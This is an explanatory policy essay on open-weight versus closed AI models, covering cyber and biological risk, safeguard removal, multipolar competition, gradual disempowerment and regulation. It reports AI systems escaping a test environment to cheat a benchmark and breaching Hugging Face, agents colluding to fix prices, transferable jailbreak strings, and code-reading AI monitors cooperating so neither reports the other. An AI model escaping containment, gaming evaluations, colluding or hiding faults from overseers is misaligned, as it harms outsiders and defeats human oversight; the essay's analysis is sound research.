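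This lag gives an unplanned head start only to defenders that can use the strongest closed models and repair their systems in time. It happens to be about as long as the 168 days in *The Oracle's Gambit*. The lag could change quickly, and AISI warns that it can't predict from its results whether open models will repeat the large improvement that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Kimi K3 hasn't repeated that improvement. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, it completed the whole 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. In a test based on 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the strongest closed models achieved the most serious kind of break-in about 20 times and K3 never did. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms,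 so K3's one success doesn't show it could break into a well-protected company.

Open models are also cheap to use. At advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the others, but someone could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus. Low prices also help defenders check their own systems, but they probably help attackers more where one success among many attempts is enough.

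### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the system got in through the software that processes uploaded datasets, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion.

The security team then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions. The team first tried closed models, but the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked requests that contained real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the closed models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. The log, which contained stolen credentials,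 never left the company.

Supporters of open models soon cited the case. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said open models had let his team work "without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026). David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, said the safeguards on American models had "impaired defensive security". Nvidia argued that defenders need to run advanced AI on their own machines because speed matters most during an attack (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). Delangue and Nvidia both have a commercial interest in open models.

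On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intrusion had come from one of its own model evaluations. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one, according to *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026). Axios reported that they had escaped from a test environment and were trying to cheat on a benchmark. OpenAI later investigated and found that an internal research model running with reduced safeguards was mainly responsible.

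The attack is therefore evidence that a closed model can seriously harm outsiders, but it isn't evidence about what criminals can do with open models. Publishing the research model's weights wouldn't have prevented the attack.

The investigation is better evidence for open weights. The team needed a model that would accept the work and keep the data private more than it needed the most capable one. But this is a single case, and Commey notes that nobody compared several models on the same log or measured how often closed models refuse legitimate investigators. Closed providers could also give verified investigators emergency access with fewer restrictions. Hugging Face advises companies to prepare a model they can run themselves before an attack, but says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

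### Biology

Software companies can send a patch to millions of computers over the internet. A vaccine takes much longer, because someone has to develop, test and manufacture it, then give it to people one at a time. In Anthropic's July statement, Dario Amodei used this difference to dispute the claim that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He worries that capable models could help people use widely available materials to quickly turn pandemic viruses into weapons, while the defence would take years even in the best case.

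AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that current models outperform experts with PhDs on open-ended biology questions and on troubleshooting laboratory work. But a model that gives good advice about an experiment may not enable a beginner to carry it out.

In mid-2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial with 153 novices to test whether AI helped them complete laboratory tasks related to work with viruses. Of those who could use AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. The models were much weaker than those of late 2026, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with newer ones.

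In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander is willing to tolerate open weights for now, even given the risk of bioterrorism. He reasons that AI would make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times as effective, and that an attack that killed two people instead of one would make governments act. He adds that most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one.

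For this to work, someone has to attempt an attack while AI's contribution is still small. If attempts happen at random and average one every two years, the chance of at least one in a three-year period is 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78%. If AI goes from doubling the danger to multiplying it by a thousand in one year, the chance falls to 39%, so there would probably be no warning. Alexander answers that AI will probably also make attempts more frequent, and that AI-assisted hacking alone would alarm governments.

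Even a timely warning wouldn't solve Amodei's problem, because a ban after the first attack could stop the next release but couldn't recall the model the attacker had used. Alexander's approach is therefore reasonable only if the models people have already downloaded can't cause a catastrophe.

Some defences don't depend on controlling AI. Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which can catch a dangerous order whichever model the customer used. Screening would help less if attackers could rely on widely available materials, as Amodei fears.

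### Do many eyes make a model safer?

Microsoft (2026) and other companies argued in their July letter that outside scrutiny makes AI safer. They compared open models with open-source software, in which outsiders can find and fix flaws that the original programmers missed. The programmer Eric Raymond summarised this in the 1990s as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow".

Open-source software has a mixed security record. In 2014 researchers discovered Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, which many websites used to encrypt their traffic. The faulty code had been public for two years. In 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that some logins took half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to a back door in a widely used compression tool and exposed it before most systems had installed the affected version. Open development helped him find the back door, but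 it had also allowed a stranger to gain the maintainer's trust and insert it.

Broader studies are inconclusive too. Landolt and colleagues cite Eric Rescorla, who in 2005 found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws substantially improves software. A year later, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful security reviews. They found that people reported fewer flaws in its older code over time, but that those flaws had typically gone unreported for at least 2.6 years.

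Letting anyone look for flaws is therefore not enough, because someone with the right skills has to do it. AI could supply some of that skill. A closed model helped find the 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in its browser, whose code is public.

An AI model is also harder to inspect than ordinary software. A programmer can read source code line by line, but model weights are billions of numbers, and researchers can't yet reliably find a model's flaws by examining them. Access to weights still helps, and AISI says certain kinds of safety research require it, including some of its own.

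In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to find strings of text that could overcome safeguards, and the same strings often worked on closed chatbots. Open weights thus helped researchers reveal a weakness across the industry, which attackers could also exploit. Closed developers could respond by updating their services, but developers of open models couldn't update the copies that people had already downloaded.

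### Safeguards that survive release

Most developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. AISI says that people who have the weights can often reverse this training easily. According to Özcan and colleagues, after gpt-oss was released, hundreds of versions appeared without its safeguards.

Even removable safeguards can be useful, because some opportunists won't bother to remove them. Commey assumes as a baseline that safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13% less useful to defenders, while sophisticated adversaries get around them completely. These numbers are guesses, and 62% is probably too high once somebody publishes a version without safeguards, since opportunists can download that instead.

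Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove and to erase dangerous knowledge from trained models, a technique called unlearning. Özcan and colleagues report criticism that these methods either damage useful abilities or fail when people try to get around them, but think it is too early to dismiss the methods.

Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing text about dangerous biology from the data. The models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier methods could withstand, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. But they could still use dangerous information given to them, for example by a search tool. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, and nobody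 knows whether the method would work as well at that size.

Amodei also thinks that recent research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on "modular training strategies" may be promising.

Removing knowledge from a model suits biology better than hacking. A programming assistant can work without knowing how to make a biological virus more dangerous, but it must recognise software flaws to repair them, and an attacker can use the same skill to find flaws to exploit.

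## What happens when many AI systems compete with one another

Even if nobody misuses an AI system, no developer dominates, and every system does what its owner wants, owners who each pursue their own interests could still produce a result that none of them wanted. A fishing fleet can deplete fish stocks in the same way, even when every boat works perfectly.

### The hopeful case

In the hopeful case, many AI systems of similar ability work for different people. If one gets out of control, the others can contain it, because no system or coalition is strong enough to take over. The systems also bargain for their users, so a tenant could have as good a negotiator as their landlord has. Bostrom, who describes this view without accepting it, compares the systems to companies that compete for customers and investors by offering them good deals.

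Companies often serve people who have no control over them, but they do so under laws against theft, fraud and violence. Bostrom doubts that a balance between AI systems would last without a state strong enough to regulate them.

Containing a dangerous system costs money. Suppose such a system threatens five owners with a loss of 10 each, and stopping it would cost 15. Together they would save 50, but no owner will spend 15 to save 10, and each may hope that another will act. A government can solve the problem by charging each owner 3 to cover the cost.

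Competition among the strong also doesn't necessarily help the weak. Bostrom points out that competition among modern humans did little for the other human species that once shared the planet. Companies compete to serve customers because they need customers' money, so the argument that competition among AI systems will benefit people holds only while people have something that those systems or their owners need.

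The systems might also share a flaw and fail together, leaving none able to contain the others. Even without a shared flaw, they can interact badly. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, when automated trading was already common, the main American share indices fell by more than 5% in minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Bostrom cites it as evidence that even very simple programs can cause failures nobody expected.

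### Digital workers

Bostrom also worries about how many AI workers competition will produce. A company has to find and train human staff, but it can copy an AI worker in minutes. He expects competing owners to keep adding AI workers until the last one added earns only what it costs to run.

Suppose a digital worker costs 2 an hour in electricity and hardware, and each earns 20 − 0.01n an hour when n of them are working. Competing owners will add workers until n is 1,800 and each earns 2. A single owner would stop at 900, where each earns 11, because adding more would reduce total profit.

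This is the process that gave buyers cheap AI in the worked example about prices, seen from the worker's side. Buyers gain, but a person who does the same job can't charge much more than 2 an hour unless customers prefer a human. Bostrom himself worries about the digital workers, who might suffer if they have feelings and their owners make them work as hard as possible, though nobody knows whether they would. He adds that a country with laws to protect them could lose the work to one without, since software can move abroad more easily than people can.

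### Failure without a culprit

The researcher Andrew Critch uses the term "multipolar failure" for a disaster that many AI systems and institutions cause together, with none of them in charge. His main example is the "production web", which he described with Stuart Russell in 2023. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes their account.

Companies automate their management because machines decide faster. They then prefer to trade with other automated companies, since dealing with humans is slower. Eventually these companies mainly supply one another, have no commercial reason to protect people, and start to harm them. A company that refuses to take part loses business to its rivals, so correcting one company or one AI system wouldn't stop the process.

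In 2024 Critch estimated a 50% chance that humanity will go extinct as a result of gradually ceding control to AI. This is a personal judgement, and it is doubtful that the companies in the production web would become independent of people. Automated companies still have shareholders, who want dividends to spend on food, houses and holidays, and other companies will want to sell them these things. The web can become independent only if shareholders lose control of their companies, perhaps because nobody understands the companies' decisions well enough to object.

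### How quickly delegation could spread

Suppose firms that hand their decisions to AI have 1% of a market, and firms run by people have the other 99%. The odds are 1 to 99. If the AI-run firms grow faster, so that these odds rise by 10% every quarter, then after t quarters:

odds = (1/99) × 1.1ᵗ

The AI-run firms have half the market when the odds reach 1, which takes ln 99/ln 1.1, or about 48 quarters (12 years). If the odds rise by 50% a quarter instead of 10%, it takes a little under three years.

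| Time since the start | AI-run firms' share, odds rise 10% a quarter | AI-run firms' share, odds rise 50% a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5% | 5% |
| 3 years | 3% | 57% |
| 5 years | 6% | 97% |
| 12 years | 49% | almost 100% |
| 16 years | 82% | almost 100% |

In the slower case, the share is only 6% after five years, so a regulator could easily conclude that little was happening.

These growth rates are illustrative. The calculation assumes that AI-run firms keep the same advantage and that no firm changes how it makes decisions. Real firms copy successful rivals, which would speed up the shift towards AI-run firms. But the advantage could shrink once AI has taken over the easy decisions, or disappear after an expensive mistake.

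Law, taxes and customers can change the advantage too. If a tax on AI-run firms reduced the growth in their odds from 10% to 2% a quarter, they would need 58 years to reach half the market. If they had to pay for all the harm their systems caused, they might not grow at all. If 40% of customers bought only from firms run by people, AI-run firms could never have more than 60% of the market.

Kulveit and colleagues favour such measures, including mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and progressive taxes on AI revenue. But they expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a rule costs, the more firms gain by evading it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind others that don't.

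### Does selection make AI selfish?

Competition could also change what AI systems are like. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies to AI three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some must spread more than others. Open models meet these conditions. Modified versions of Qwen, for example, differ from one another, but each resembles the model it was made from, and some are much more popular than others.

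Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish AI systems, meaning those whose behaviour helps them spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it. In one of his examples, some companies tell their AI not to break the law, while others tell it not to get caught breaking the law. The second kind of AI has all the options of the first plus some illegal ones, so it will tend to make more money and more companies will copy it.

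How much a company gains from the looser rule depends on enforcement. Suppose an offence brings in 10 and the authorities detect one in five. With a fine of 30, the company expects to gain 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 4 from each offence. With a fine of 60, it expects to lose 2. Selection then favours the law-abiding system without any improvement in the AI's values.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that domestication also meets Lewontin's conditions. Farmers choose which animals reproduce and often choose docile ones. Developers can likewise select AI systems for obedience, and they can foresee some effects of a change, whereas natural evolution involves no foresight. Boudry and Friederich also note that developers borrow ideas from one another's systems, so lines of descent mix and natural selection has less effect. They agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems would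 be very dangerous if they reproduced without human supervision.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction, according to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). In their "breeder" scenarios, people choose which systems to copy, whereas in "ecosystem" scenarios selection happens without human control.

Open development increases borrowing between developers, which, according to Boudry and Friederich, weakens natural selection. But it also makes copying harder to control, since even an AI agent could copy an open model if it had access to a suitable server.

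Human control over copying doesn't guarantee good results for outsiders either. People have bred dogs to fight, for example. An AI that perfectly obeys a ruthless owner is domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense, but it can still harm other people.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future even if every AI system did what its owner asked. They think economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and shop, but more because institutions need human work. Workers have received about 60% of American national income for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

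If AI does the work that institutions now rely on people to do, and does it better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to keep people satisfied. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 and all of it goes to people. Later it produces 1,000, of which people receive 15%, or 150. They are richer than before but direct only 15% of spending, which is relative disempowerment. If their share falls to 5%, they receive 50 and are poorer than at the start, which is absolute disempowerment. They could also become poorer with a 15% share if AI companies bid up the price of land and energy.

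People would presumably notice and object, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that each remedy can weaken another protection. If governments tax AI companies and give the money to citizens, people can still buy what they need, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. Companies can also use their growing profits to lobby against restrictions and influence public opinion.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes the problem worse and leaves out strikes, political movements and other resistance that could slow or reverse the process. He also argues that people act on what they expect, as depositors do when a rumour of bankruptcy causes a run on a bank. Fear of AI could therefore cause a major social conflict before AI itself has had much effect.

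There was some resistance in 2026, when employees of AI companies asked the American government to help slow development. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they discuss why it might fail more than how strong it could be. Jedlička's argument makes a smooth loss of human power seem less likely, but it doesn't necessarily make a good outcome more likely, since the conflict he expects could be destructive.

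Neither side offers a measurement that would settle the matter. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measurements that would help, such as AI's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. If both rose while wages and political rights held up, their argument would look weaker.

Open weights could support one proposal, AI delegates that represent people's interests. If a delegate runs on its owner's computer, no company controls it. But a delegate doesn't make its owner's labour more valuable, and people with more computing power could run better delegates or more of them.

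### Experiments with copies of one model

Researchers have begun to test how AI agents treat one another. In most of these experiments, all the agents are copies of one model.

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had five copies of a language model share a simulated lake. The lake held up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever the agents left doubled each month up to that limit, so together they could take 50 tons a month, or 10 each, indefinitely. They could talk after each catch. Most of the models overfished until the stock collapsed, and even the best kept its shared resources going for the full year in fewer than 54% of runs. Talking helped, and so did prompting the agents to consider what would happen if everyone did the same.

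More capable models don't always cooperate better. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which agents chose how much to contribute to a common fund and could join a group that punished free-riders. Some ordinary language models kept contributing a lot, while OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before they answer, often relied on others to contribute.

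Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes tested how selection affects cooperation in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Agents could give resources to others, who received twice what the giver lost. After each generation, the richest half survived and passed on their strategies. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more generous over time, but groups of GPT-4o agents didn't. Selection can favour cooperation, at least where agents know how others have behaved, but the result depends on the model.

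Cooperation between sellers can hurt buyers. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Nobody told the agents to collude, and they couldn't talk to each other, but they settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of their instructions had a large effect on how far above that level the prices were.

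### Experiments with rival models

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments, along with classic strategies such as tit for tat. Players that did better became more common in the next round. Google's Gemini models exploited opponents that always cooperated and retaliated against those that didn't. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even in hostile groups, where they did very badly. These results fit Hendrycks's argument better than the Claude groups' growing generosity does, because here trusting players could meet opponents willing to exploit them.

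Rival agents can also collude. In February 2026 the company Andon Labs reported on a simulation in which AI agents ran competing vending machines. Claude Opus 4.6, which had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, recruited its three competitors to fix prices. Because this was a simulation with an unusually aggressive instruction, it doesn't show how often agents would collude in ordinary business.

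The optimistic case for competition among AI agents assumes that they bargain well for their users. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu and colleagues had agents built on different models negotiate over consumer goods. Stronger models got better deals, and some agents spent more than their user's budget. Open models help if they give more people a good negotiator, but someone with a weaker model could do worse than if they had bargained themselves.

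Competition also fails to reward quality if customers' agents choose badly between offers. Microsoft researchers built a simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. All the models they tested strongly favoured the first offer, which made replying quickly 10 to 30 times as advantageous as making a better offer. Businesses in such a market would compete on speed rather than quality.

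Comparing these experiments can't show whether copies cooperate more than rivals do, because the games and models differ. Olivia Long and Carter Teplica (2025) came closer to a direct test in *The AI in the Mirror* by telling models either that they were playing against another AI or that they were playing against themselves. This significantly changed how willing the models were to cooperate, so safety tests that use only copies may be misleading about a market with many developers. Copies can also cooperate outside games. During the Hugging Face attack, some of OpenAI's agents ended their own runs to get information for others.

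### Agents that can read one another's code

Two programs that make a deal may be able to read each other's code, whereas people can't inspect each other's intentions. Game theorists study this kind of code-reading in "program games", in which each player submits a program that reads the opponent's program before it acts.

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 2 each if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 3 and the other loses 1. Both defect, for the same reason that both developers rushed in the earlier race example.

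A program called CliqueBot cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. If both players submit CliqueBot, each earns 2. A player who switches to any other program earns at most 0, because CliqueBot defects against it, so neither has a reason to switch. CliqueBot's weakness is that a single character of difference between the two programs prevents cooperation.

DupocBot, which Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell introduced in 2022, can also cooperate with programs that differ from it. Its name is short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none.

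Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the limit on proof length is high enough, even though each cooperates only after proving that the other will. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem, which states that if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", the system can also prove the statement. Here, the statement is "both programs cooperate". If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this conditional, so it can also prove the statement. Both programs find that proof and cooperate.

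*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studied eight such programs. When every program could read its opponent's code, some equilibria had full cooperation, one had partial cooperation and others had none. The paper then simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation. With a larger set of ten programs, 97.5% did.

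They also gave the programs incomplete information about their opponents. Transparency ranged from 0, when a program learned nothing about its opponent's identity, to 1, when it knew exactly which program it faced. Each program cooperated only if it was confident enough that it faced an opponent it would cooperate with.

| Confidence a program needs before it cooperates | Lowest transparency that allows full cooperation |
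|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 |
| 80% | 0.48 |
| 100% | 1 |

These figures are for programs that learn how their opponents behave. The shift from defection to cooperation is abrupt as transparency increases. With a required confidence of 80%, both programs defect in every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47, while every simulated population reaches full cooperation at 0.48.

Duclaux and colleagues treat this cooperation as a danger because they have in mind AI systems that check one another for developers. If two such systems cooperate, neither reports the other's faults. Their game has only two players and no payoff for anyone else, so it doesn't measure the harm to outsiders.

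The earlier pricing example shows how large that harm could be. Suppose two hosts serve the whole market, and each lets a program set its price. If both charge 60, they split the monopoly profit of 1,600, earning 800 each. Normally, they would undercut each other until the price was close to 20. But if each program can verify that the other will charge 60 only as long as both do, neither host gains by undercutting. The price then stays at 60, and buyers lose 2,400 of surplus compared with a price of 20.

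Open weights make AI agents easier to study, but they don't yet make them as transparent as the programs in these games. Those programs are a few lines long, whereas nobody can prove how a model with billions of parameters will behave. An owner can also publish one set of weights and secretly run another. Duclaux and colleagues prove that programs can't sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if both players can secretly change what their programs do.

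Better ways to verify which model is running would help two sellers' AI systems keep an agreement to overcharge customers as much as they would help two developers' systems keep an agreement about safety.

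## What rules each view supports

A government that thinks open competition corrects its own failures has little reason to restrict it. A more cautious government might keep open competition but add safety tests, a head start for defenders and public funding. If competition fails for the most capable models, someone has to decide who may build or publish them, even if competition works well for all other models.

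| Rule | Who enforces or funds it | Main harm it addresses | Cost to competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties for misuse | Police and courts | Fraud, hacking and other crimes | Very low |
| Testing above a threshold | A testing agency | Dangerous releases | Delay, and fixed costs that hurt small developers most |
| Early access for defenders | The developer | Attacks on software that nobody has fixed yet | Favours the companies it chooses |
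| Public AI | Governments | Dependence on a few companies | May crowd out private developers |
| Defensive technology | Governments and donors | Epidemics and break-ins | Almost none |
| Licensing | A regulator | Catastrophic accidents and misuse | High, since newcomers need permission |
| Chip controls | Export authorities | Military dominance by authoritarian states | Weaker foreign developers |
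| Agreement on pace | Governments or the companies | Racing | Highest, since rivals agree not to outdo one another |

### If open competition works by itself

In their July letter, Microsoft and its co-signatories asked the American government to expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers, and to invest in shared datasets, tools and tests. They also asked it to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". They would keep distillation legal and use targeted laws against companies that extract a rival's model unlawfully.

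The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that security concerns apply to AI in general, so no rule should single out open models. It cites the Hugging Face investigation, saying that an open model helped the investigators. It wrongly names Claude as the attacker, but this error doesn't affect its point about the open model.

Under this approach, prosecutors pursue a person who used a model to commit fraud as they would any other fraudster. Developers don't need permission, so the approach restricts competition very little.

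The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984 when penalties after the event work better than rules beforehand. Penalties work better when the people taking a risk understand it better than officials do. They are also cheap to administer because courts act only when something goes wrong. They work badly when offenders can't pay for the harm or are likely to escape punishment. If an attacker who owns $100,000 does $100 million of damage, a court can recover only a thousandth of it. Prison is a stronger deterrent, unless the attacker is in a country that won't extradite them.

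Making developers pay for the harm would solve the problem of offenders who can't afford to, but it could stop useful releases. Suppose publishing a model earns its developer 5, benefits other people by 100 and causes 20 of expected harm. Society gains 85, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose 15, so it wouldn't publish. A closed developer has less of this problem because it can charge users for more of the benefit.

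### If it works under conditions

In his July statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, controls on chips, and action against industrial-scale distillation. He opposed banning American companies from using Chinese open models because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

A case in South Korea later illustrated his point. Over a few days in late September and early October, someone broke into several of the country's largest banks. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Banning American companies from using DeepSeek would have made no difference.

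**Testing.** A developer whose model passed a capability threshold would have to let an agency test it for hacking, biological and loss-of-control risks before release. Weaker models, including most from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

Open and closed models could face the same standard, but the tests would have to differ. According to an essay in Tech Policy Press, some people see no point in testing an open model's safeguards because users can remove them. The agency could instead test the model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It might then approve a model for closed use but reject it for open release, without any special rule against open models.

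Tests also misclassify some models. Suppose 5 of every 100 models above the threshold are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of those but fails 5% of the safe ones. For every 100 models tested, it blocks 4.5 dangerous ones and 4.75 safe ones, so more than half of the blocked models are safe. It also misses one dangerous model for every 200 models tested.

Mandatory testing can still have little force. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed framework in which CAISI, the federal testing centre, would evaluate models before release but couldn't block them. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. If it could finish only ten evaluations a year and developers submitted twenty models, they could release the other ten untested.

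Developers abroad could ignore the tests. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work. He thinks China might cooperate on preventing AI-assisted biological weapons because such weapons threaten China too.

The other worry is capture, in which established companies shape safety rules to keep rivals out. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), David Sacks warned that closer scrutiny of open models could have this effect. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute said that many safety concerns are "very genuinely held", but that OpenAI and Anthropic are also vulnerable to cheaper rivals.

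Compliance costs can favour large companies even if nobody intends it. If audits cost $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million but 0.02% for one that earns $50 billion. Exempting smaller developers avoids this problem but can also exempt capable models. A June 2026 draft of a federal bill covered only developers of the most powerful models with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Moonshot's was about $300 million when it was preparing to launch Kimi K3. A threshold based on a model's abilities would be harder to administer but would match the danger more closely.

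**Early access and delay.** Giving defenders a model first lets them repair their systems before attackers get it, as Mozilla did with Firefox. A developer can also widen access in stages. According to SmarterX, Thinking Machines Lab proposes starting with a monitored service and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it.

The developer usually runs such a scheme and decides who gets in, which can distort competition. Anthropic gave members of its Project Glasswing exclusive access to Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports an argument that this could violate American antitrust law, since members get a much stronger model than their competitors can buy. A government could reduce the problem by setting public criteria for access, but it couldn't stop a foreign rival from ending the head start by publishing an equivalent model.

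**Public AI.** Governments can pay for computing, data and models that anyone may use. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model, and its training recipe. Public funding keeps models available when companies stop publishing theirs.

Hedlin argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) that the United States should make safer open models a national priority, or the world will build on Chinese ones. Mint reports that the House committees want a national initiative combining public computing, shared evaluation and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training.

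The main risk is that governments spend too little to keep up with the frontier. A government could also use its funding to influence a model's answers, or cancel the project after an election.

**Defensive technology.** Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". He agrees with accelerationists that technology has done enormous good, but thinks its direction matters as much as its speed. He wants faster progress on technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, preferably ones that don't need a central authority to decide who deserves protection.

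Buterin's examples of defences include air filters, early detection of epidemics, software mathematically proven to lack certain flaws, and Community Notes, which lets users of a social network attach corrections to misleading posts. These defences work whether an attacker uses an open model, a closed one or none, and they don't restrict developers.

However, defensive technology might not be ready in time. A developer can publish a model in an afternoon, but filtering the air in a country's schools and offices would take years. Private investors also tend to underfund such defences because people can benefit from cleaner air without paying for it.

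### If it fails at the frontier

Some dangers may be too severe or too sudden for a government to wait for the first case before acting. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander favours putting political effort into preventive rules only when waiting for an early warning would leave too little time to respond. He thinks criminal hacking with open models doesn't meet this standard but a takeover by superintelligent AI does, because such an AI would hide its intentions until it could win.

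Under a licensing system, a developer needs a regulator's approval before it trains or releases a model, and the regulator can refuse or revoke it. The regulator could use this power to limit catastrophic risks, but also to protect established companies or punish a developer for political reasons.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #179 Part 2* that the FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026, contains both a licensing scheme and an emergency shutdown power. He had not yet read the whole bill, but understood that full licensing would apply only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending. He worried that a single Commerce Department official would control enforcement, and that the law could have no effect if that official were uninterested.

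Mowshowitz also pointed out that critics of such bills want a law that lets anyone publish any open model, whatever officials decide, but also prevents catastrophes that an open model might cause, and no law can do both. Officials with the power to intervene would have to use it before an open release, because an emergency order can't recall the weights.

American constitutional law complicates limits on open release. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment's protection of free speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still classify restrictions on open release as an administrative prior restraint, in which officials block publication in advance. American courts are especially suspicious of such restraints.

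**Chip controls.** Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. That government could keep its model secret, so rules about open weights do little to prevent this. Chip controls address it more directly, because China can't make enough advanced chips itself. They also slow the development of Chinese open models, which many businesses elsewhere use.

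The Commerce Department enforces the American controls, but companies can get around them by smuggling chips, renting them through data centres abroad, or distilling American models so that they need fewer chips. Amodei's measure is meant to prevent distillation.

The government can also weaken its own rules. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that after months of lobbying by Nvidia, the administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the administration had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. In November it issued an interim rule against renting restricted chips through foreign data centres and put seven South-East Asian companies on its trade blacklist.

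Under an agreement on pace, the leading developers all slow down together and none loses its place, which is why a common rule made the race much safer in Gan's model. In his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei proposed starting with independent evaluators inside each company, then moving to coordination between companies and finally between governments.

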